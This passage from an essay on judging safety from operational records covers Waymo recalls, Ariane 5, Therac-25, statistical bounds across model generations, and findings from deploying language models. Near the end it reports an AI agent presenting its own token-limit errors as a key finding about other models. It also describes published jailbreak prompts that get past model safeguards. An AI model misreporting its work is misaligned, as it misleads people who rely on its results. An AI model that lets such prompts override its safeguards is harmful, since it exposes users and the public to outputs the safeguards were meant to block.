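Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. By the rule of three, even with no deaths over that distance, there would be only just enough data to show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths and acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers on deaths. Its category for serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category were fatal. Three fatal crashes would be close to the number expected from human drivers, and zero would be weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because the expected number of such crashes for human drivers is 58.

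Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, provided that the crashes Waymo still has are not unusually lethal. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened to human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver of the vehicle that started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver of the other vehicle. These results are encouraging, but simulations of human crashes cannot reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

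### What the comparison leaves out

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark comes from the same cities, so Waymo doesn't gain an unfair advantage merely by driving in easy ones, but the choice of cities limits where the result applies. None of them gets much snow, for example, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

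The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. Waymo's adjustments also don't account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Another complaint is that a car without a driver has one fewer person to injure. That can't explain much of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same proportion as crashes that injured someone.

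A more important qualification is that the crash rate describes the cars together with the remote workers who assist them. When a Waymo encounters something unusual, it can request information about the scene from one of these workers. The crash rate is the right figure for a passenger deciding whether to use the service, but it does not show how safely the cars would drive if the workers were unavailable or had too many requests at once.

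Waymo also combines the miles driven under all its software releases, and the resulting average can hide a fault in the latest one. The company argues that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes to analyse.

A self-driving car can also cause harm without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge noted that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data. The faults below became known mainly through traffic citations, company monitoring and incidents without injuries.

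### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Over the next two months, police issued 12 citations for similar behaviour. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

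The cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses. It caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August, in which Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and the old feature then moved the car out of the way. Every car with the new release had the fault, despite the millions of miles driven before it.

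A test could probably have found this fault. Engineers know that cars must stop for school buses, and they could have replayed recorded encounters through the new software. But they would have needed encounters that triggered the fault, which appeared only when the prediction was wrong in a particular way.

Waymo tried to remove the limit by changing the software. It finished updating the cars on 17 November and issued a recall in December, which for a driverless car can mean a formal notice of a defect and a software update. There had been no collisions. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That alone does not prove that the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two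 months, while the period after the update was almost a year. To judge the fix, the regulator would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus. The later reports do suggest that the fix did not remove the problem completely.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect affects 3,791 vehicles on higher-speed roads and warns that a car could lose control in the water.

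Here the car detected the danger but responded badly. Waymo's engineers had clearly anticipated floods, since the software could detect them, so they could have simulated the same scene at different speeds before release. Finding the problem through ordinary test driving would have been much harder, because few miles include a deep flood on a fast road.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These measures kept cars from reaching the limit but did not remove it, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. This is a sensible response to a single incident, but it depends on predicting where the water will be, so an unexpected flood could still put a car in the same situation.

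### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026. In six cases in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction zones.

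In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the cars' behaviour to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

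The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

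California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and noted that earlier corrective measures had followed similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both public service and driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other market, its second freeway pause of the year, while its cars continued to drive on city streets.

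The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash figures, which exclude freeways. The company also reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they would not have counted as injury crashes anyway. California acted on these near misses before a worker was hurt, whereas NASA had treated the damage to the shuttle's O-rings as evidence of a safety margin.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, as one would expect when many cars run the same software and encounter the same closure. The 13 incidents in April and May are therefore closer to three independent trials than to 13.

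Waymo could have found some of these faults by putting out cones and signs on a test track. But roadworks vary widely, and the company presumably believed it had tested the June software well enough to return to freeways. The later failures suggest that its tests didn't include enough of the layouts that cars encounter on public roads. Testing more layouts would help, though nobody can be sure in advance that the tests cover them all.

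On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for this problem by the end of the month, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. This prevents the problem more completely than the flood restrictions do, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane.

The other recall was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected this with new software before filing the notice. An officer's hand signals are easy to stage in a test, so this fault probably could have been found before release. The fix is meant to remove the limit, but the school bus case is a reason to wait for more encounters with officers before concluding that it has.

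California will lift the freeway ban only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over just before a car reaches the cones, Waymo will have to estimate whether the car would have stopped by itself.

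## Comparable trials and why frontier models have few

Waymo adds up the miles its cars have driven under many software releases. The total is good evidence about the latest release only if the miles are comparable. Trials are comparable when, before seeing the outcomes, we have no reason to treat them differently. For example, the manager of the accounting office might learn that the agent made a mistake on one of 20 days of invoices, but not which day. The days are comparable if the manager thinks each is equally likely to be the day of the mistake, but not if the ninth seems more likely because the agent met its first foreign invoices then.

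Statisticians call this property exchangeability. For three trials of which one fails, it requires that

P(fail, pass, pass) = P(pass, fail, pass) = P(pass, pass, fail)

and the same must hold for any other number of trials and failures. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that trials in an unlimited series with this property behave as if they were independent and shared a single unknown failure rate. Those are the assumptions behind the rule of three.

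Trials can be comparable without being identical. If a manager has no idea which of two invoices with different layouts is harder, the invoices are comparable for that manager until he or she learns which is harder. People also have to judge whether trials are comparable before they know the outcomes, because after a failure an engineer can nearly always find something unusual about that trial and argue that it shouldn't count.

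Each trial tests a system under particular operating conditions, and a change in either the system or the conditions can be a reason to treat the next trial differently.

### The same software on a different rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Those units ran practically the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

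One routine in that software lined up the sensors before launch. On earlier Arianes, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could more quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but they kept it to stay consistent with the earlier rockets, presumably because they thought "it was not wise to make changes in software which worked well".

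The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down. The backup unit had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

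Engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those three could not get too large. They were right about the velocity number for Ariane 4, whose flight path could not push it past the limit. Another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would therefore not have exposed the danger to Ariane 5.

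The engineers knew that Ariane 5's flight path differed from Ariane 4's, which gave them a reason to treat the flights differently. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for the units. They also used simulated units in the main system tests, partly because they regarded the real ones as already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with realistic signals would have exposed the fault. The units' record on Ariane 4 contributed to the failure mainly by making such a test seem unnecessary.

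### The same fault without the safeguard

Ariane 5's software ran under new flight conditions, while in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, the important change was to the hardware around the software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted the software from the earlier Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that in both of those machines the computer was a convenience added to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop a dangerous beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

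Investigators traced two of the overdoses, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, to a fault in how the software handled corrections. In the first, the operator typed "x" for X-ray treatment by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss it. The machine then set the beam for one treatment and the equipment in its path for the other.

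The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students started using it, then not at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam off every time, so the software failed regularly without injuring anyone, and a count of injuries alone would have missed the problem.

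In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but gave no justification. The US Food and Drug Administration required AECL only to show that the machine was "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market, rather than to obtain full approval.

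The Therac-25 also built up a reassuring record. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with it over two years. During those years, the clinic's operator became a fast typist. The fault occurred only when someone edited the settings quickly, so the same machine was now being used under different conditions.

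Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, and that reusing well-tested software does not make a new system safe. Manufacturers have only partly learned this. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still fit.

### Proven in use, and no worse than before

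Engineers still have good reasons to reuse old evidence. In a "proven in use" argument, they claim that a component is safe because it has worked for a long time elsewhere. In a "no worse than before" argument, they claim that a new system or setting is at least as safe as one people already accept. The Therac-25 reached the market on a "no worse than before" argument.

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still evidence, though somewhat weaker.

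Ladkin and Littlewood defend the strict rule with an example in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A customer could have a long, clean operating record in which that combination never occurred. If it occasionally occurs in the customer's own application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the record. The usual formulas therefore cannot guarantee anything when conditions are merely similar. A record from similar conditions could still be useful, though, and Salako and colleagues don't ask for a guarantee.

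The simplest compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is a tenth, 1,000 old trials count as 100 new ones. The fraction is hard to choose because the old record contains no information about how relevant it is.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, derive the exchange rate from an assessor's stated beliefs, using conservative Bayesian inference. Their example is a car that has driven through a winter without failures and will now drive through a summer in the same city. They want to be confident that it will fail in fewer than one driving scenario in 1,000, and they make these assumptions:

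- The car and its software stay the same, and only the season changes.
- Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in winter, and equally confident about summer.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.
- Within each season, every scenario has the same chance of failure and the outcomes are independent.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by supposing that adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving but 9% of summer driving. This difference makes the belief reasonable, but choosing 90% instead of 70% or 99% is still a judgement.

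After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the car. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so each winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a summer one.

More winter driving would add very little. As a simplified example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the car is safe in both seasons, a 10% chance that it is unsafe in both, and a 10% chance that it is safe in winter but unsafe in summer. A very long clean winter practically rules out a car that is unsafe in both seasons, which raises the chance that the car is safe in summer to 80 out of 90, or 89%. But winter driving can never rule out a car that is unsafe only in summer, because that car would also have had a clean winter. To rule that out, the assessor needs summer driving or a better reason to believe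 that summer is no worse.

Salako and colleagues found that a very long record in one setting can reduce confidence about another. In their example, a company has tested its cars in one city and wants to show that they cause at most one death per 100 million miles in a second. It starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. Miles without a death in the first city raise its confidence about the second until they reach about 460 million, after which more miles lower it. A record that long suggests that the cars are almost perfect in the first city, and the company's stated beliefs don't rule out cars that are almost perfect there but poor in the second. This probably means that the company has left out something it believes about how the two cities are related, not that it should stop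 driving.

### What a record leaves out

An assessor also needs to know how a system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can make a car brake. The monitor can fail by making the car brake for no reason or by missing a real danger, but many logs record only that a failure occurred.

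The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. Suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who doesn't know the type of mistake would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who does know would need about 10 trillion. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so seeing that kind even once would be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who has only the total number of failures can't take this into account. With slightly weaker starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions would restore confidence.

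These are worst cases, and the targets are illustrative, but they show that an assessor who tries to be cautious with a crude record can end up far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment, and for frontier models those intervals are short.

### Many conversations, few models

At the rate of 100 million conversations a day assumed earlier, a service would reach a billion conversations in ten days. There are far fewer distinct models, and each stays in service for only a year or two. The table gives retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for the OpenAI model, from a customer email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*. Each model's time in service is counted from the date in its technical name, which is usually close to its release date.

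| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 20 June 2024 | 29 October 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 11 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

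Customers usually have to move to another model when theirs is retired, though Anthropic, for example, still offers Claude 3 Opus to paying subscribers. A newer model often arrives long before the old one is retired. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later.

Between versions, a developer may change the training data, the model's design, the later stages of training and the safeguards. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), a vendor's guide for customers who have to switch, warns that a new version may refuse different requests or format its instructions to other software differently, without any error message. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the old one is retired, which would be unnecessary if experience with the old model carried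 over.

A year of use gives few trials of slow work. If the accounting office uses a model for 14 months, it can check the model on 14 sets of monthly accounts but only one or two sets of annual accounts. The model is then retired, and the office has to start a new tally for its replacement or decide how much of the old one still counts.

What counts as a trial depends on the question. If the question is how often the current model gives wrong tax advice, each conversation is a trial, and there are plenty. If the question is whether the next model will have some serious hidden fault, each model is a trial. A billion conversations with one model may show beyond doubt that it doesn't have the fault, but together they count as only one trial.

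### Ten clean generations

Suppose that ten generations of frontier models have come and gone without causing a catastrophe, and that the next one is truly comparable with them. The exact bound for ten clean trials is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 26% for the next generation. That figure is an upper bound, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give an estimate of 1 in 12, or about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 clean generations. Even at one release every seven weeks, that would take 40 years, and models released so close together would hardly be separate trials.

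However, the next generation is not comparable to the previous ten. If people were told that exactly one of the eleven generations causes a catastrophe, but not which one, most would bet on the eleventh, because it is the most capable and probably has access to the most tools. Hardly anyone would bet on the first, a much weaker model that fewer people used. People have a reason to treat the eleventh generation differently before seeing any outcome, so the 26% bound does not apply to it.

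The true risk could be higher or lower than the bound. A new model may have better safeguards than its predecessors, and developers may have learned from earlier mistakes. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could point to better weather when they compared seasons, and a developer who wants to argue that a new model is no worse than the old one has a harder task. The developer has to show that the safety improvements outweigh the effects of greater ability. That may be easy for ordinary mistakes, which tend to become rarer as models improve, but it is much harder for harms that only a very capable model could cause.

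### Copies, users and new situations

Running many copies of a model helps less than it seems to, because they all share the same faults. The backup unit on Ariane 5 gave no protection because it was identical to the primary unit. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working. A thousand copies could have run for years with a good signal without revealing the dependence, then all failed together when the signal was lost.

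Copies of a language model give partly random answers, so a large number of conversations can reveal mistakes that are rare in familiar situations. But no number of copies can reveal bad behavior in a situation that none of them has met.

The people who use a model also change. The operator in Tyler became faster, and experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions one by one less often than new users do. A clean record gives people a reason to supervise less, so the conditions that produced the record may not last.

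Attackers change the conditions on purpose. Suppose that only one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, this would happen by chance about once a day. If somebody publishes such a prompt, thousands of people can send it within an hour, even though the model hasn't changed. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly point out that an insider who knew the right inputs could trigger the maintenance mode almost continuously.

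New abilities also create situations that no earlier model could encounter. An agent that can't finish the annual accounts has no chance to file them wrongly. Once a model can finish them, the office may let it send them to the tax authority, and no earlier model has a record on that job. Similarly, if only the last three of the ten generations were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the first seven provide as little evidence as the Ariane 4 flights did, and the bound rises from 26% to 63%.

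### What neighbouring generations can show

Earlier generations are still informative because developers usually reuse much of their data, code and training methods, and many releases are modest revisions of the one before. Someone who knows how GPT-6.1 Sol behaved can probably predict a good deal about GPT-6.2 Sol. Salako and colleagues' general point, that small changes rarely ruin a system, supports this. If models change gradually, each generation is a reasonable guide to the next, though the first may be almost no guide to the tenth.

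This reply is convincing for common failures, where millions of conversations with the old model give a precise failure rate and the new rate is probably similar. It is weaker for rare failures, because old evidence quickly loses value. Suppose the latest generation's record is worth 80% of a fully comparable trial, the one before it 80% of that, and so on. Ten clean generations then add up to about 3.6 comparable trials, which gives a bound of 57%. Even an endless series of clean generations would add up to only four trials and a bound of 53%.

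Change can also be sudden, as when OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated abruptly in 2026. Even a change that looks small can matter a great deal. After one Waymo update, some cars drove past stopped school buses.

The "no worse than before" argument is strongest when a change can only remove failures. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the accounting office adds a program that can block payments but never make them, every wrong payment that still gets through would also have got through without it. So the rate of wrong payments cannot rise, whatever it was before, unless the clerks check less carefully because they trust the program. Retraining doesn't give this assurance, because it can remove some failures and introduce others.

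Developers can test how well one model's record predicts the next model's mistakes. Before each release, they can use the predecessor's record to estimate how often the new model will make each kind of mistake, then compare the estimates with what happens in use. Accurate estimates over several releases would justify giving old records more weight for those kinds of mistakes. They would not show how much weight to give old records when judging the risk of a catastrophe that no model has yet caused.

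## What use has revealed about language models and agents

People who use language models keep finding things that the developers did not know about: abilities that nobody had tried to draw out, weaknesses that high benchmark scores had hidden, and harmful behaviour that tests before release had missed. Much of this evidence comes from deployment, and the rest comes from experiments in which researchers set realistic tasks and measure the results. The experiments are smaller, but they can include a comparison that ordinary use lacks, such as how long the same job takes without AI.

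### Abilities found after training

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and in June 2020 began letting outside developers build products on it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that early experiments at the company showed GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to write software. OpenAI then trained Codex, a model specialised in code.

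Customers found further uses. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) mentions products that summarised huge amounts of written feedback, which had not been feasible before. The company had first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project, and its tests covered only tasks that somebody had thought of.

Step-by-step prompting is a clearer case because the model stayed the same. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 school arithmetic problems that each take several steps. It got 17.7% right, and 78.7% when they added the words "Let's think step by step". On a harder set, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Wei, Wang and colleagues had shown earlier that year that including a few worked examples in the prompt has a similar effect. Most earlier tests had asked for the answer straight away, so they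 had measured what the model could do without writing out intermediate steps. The theorem that explains how much written steps can add came two years later.

A developer who used the old scores to argue that GPT-3 was too weak at arithmetic to be dangerous would have underestimated its ability by a factor of about four, and could have learned this only from a prompt someone else had written.

More recent discoveries are often about how long people can leave an agent alone. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models can handle and the autonomy users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

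It is hard to say how much of this was existing ability that staff learned to use. The news site The Decoder notes that users were gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks while the product was also improving. It adds that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar claims about unused ability. All three companies sell AI, so they benefit if customers believe they should use more of it. The overhang is probably real, but nobody has measured its size.

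### How much people let agents do

A survey of software developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that the limits users impose on agents are a poor guide to the limits of the agents' ability. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. The limits would be a rough guide to ability if users gave agents more freedom on the tasks that agents do well, but the ratings differed much more between developers than between activities. Differences between developers and between activities together explained only about 30% of the variation. The rest may come from individual habits, things the survey did not ask about, or errors in the ratings.

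The design of a product also limits what users can choose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents on the market and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. With five, users could not easily intervene after sending a request until the agent had finished.

Companies sometimes reduce the autonomy they give AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The drop may partly reflect who happened to answer, but it shows that the trend towards more autonomy is not steady.

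Even a person who has the final say on every decision may be supervising an agent less than it appears. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the option's merits cannot explain why they agreed so often. This was an experiment, not a deployment, and the analysts had less at stake than they would at work. But if they behave similarly at work, a record of human approval is only weak evidence that an agent's choice was good.

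### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, there was good reason to think AI made programmers faster. Models did well on programming benchmarks, and two earlier experiments had found that AI cut task time by 21% and 56%. But the 56% result came from programmers writing a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Other studies had counted lines of code or submissions, which can both increase without anyone getting more done.

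Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a more realistic trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

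The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In the raw data the difference was 34%, but by the developers' own estimates the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this.

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, experts in economics 61, and experts in machine learning 62. After finishing all their tasks, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes.

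Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it did not help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

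Benchmarks had missed all this because their tasks are mostly self-contained and a program grades the answers. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code these projects needed, but it left out documentation and tests that the projects' reviewers required.

The code written in the trial went into real projects, but the researchers chose when the developers could use AI. The sample was small, and the confidence interval, 2% to 39%, only just excluded zero. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the result, and think AI may well have sped up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

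The developers' mistaken beliefs matter more to anyone who studies deployment, because companies learn much of what they know about the benefits of AI by asking users. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group.

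### A comparison that people no longer wanted to make

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they point the other way:

| Developers | Data collected | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
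| 10 of the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change. The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

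Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the experiment will find that AI saves nothing. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people, and it found time hard to measure when a developer ran several agents at once.

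The direction of the change is believable, since the tools had improved and developers were turning down paid work to avoid working without them. But that reluctance is weak evidence that the tools made developers faster, because developers in the original study also liked the tools and were wrong about how much time the tools saved.

### Record benchmark scores and failed office tasks

While METR's trials measured people working with AI, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, tested whether AI could do its staff's work alone. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, suggested that people try AI on tasks they do regularly and repeat the test as models improve. The AI failed all of Ho's own tasks.

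The group then built a larger version with 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to planning research. Staff graded the models' work against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

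Some of the mistakes would have been hard for an automatic grader to catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that its message was unclear.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models, including the two that then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, so choosing a model by its rank on the index would not have given an employer work of that quality.

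Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks make models look better. Benchmarks tend to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with the benchmark in mind.

Epoch's test imitates deployment, since nobody was relying on the work. It covers 11 tasks at one small organisation, and its pass mark is demanding. A model that fails can still be useful, because human employees also get drafts back with corrections. Its usefulness depends on how much work it takes to check the output. If the accounting office's agent gets most of the quarterly accounts right, a clerk still has to find the errors, which may take nearly as long as doing the accounts.

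### Harm that developers had not looked for

Before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, it studied how people might misuse a language model, especially for political influence campaigns. It wrote its rules and built its detection systems with such dangers in mind. In its 2022 account, OpenAI says it had by then stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had not expected to be common, such as spam advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

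OpenAI had capped the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular might be the greater danger.

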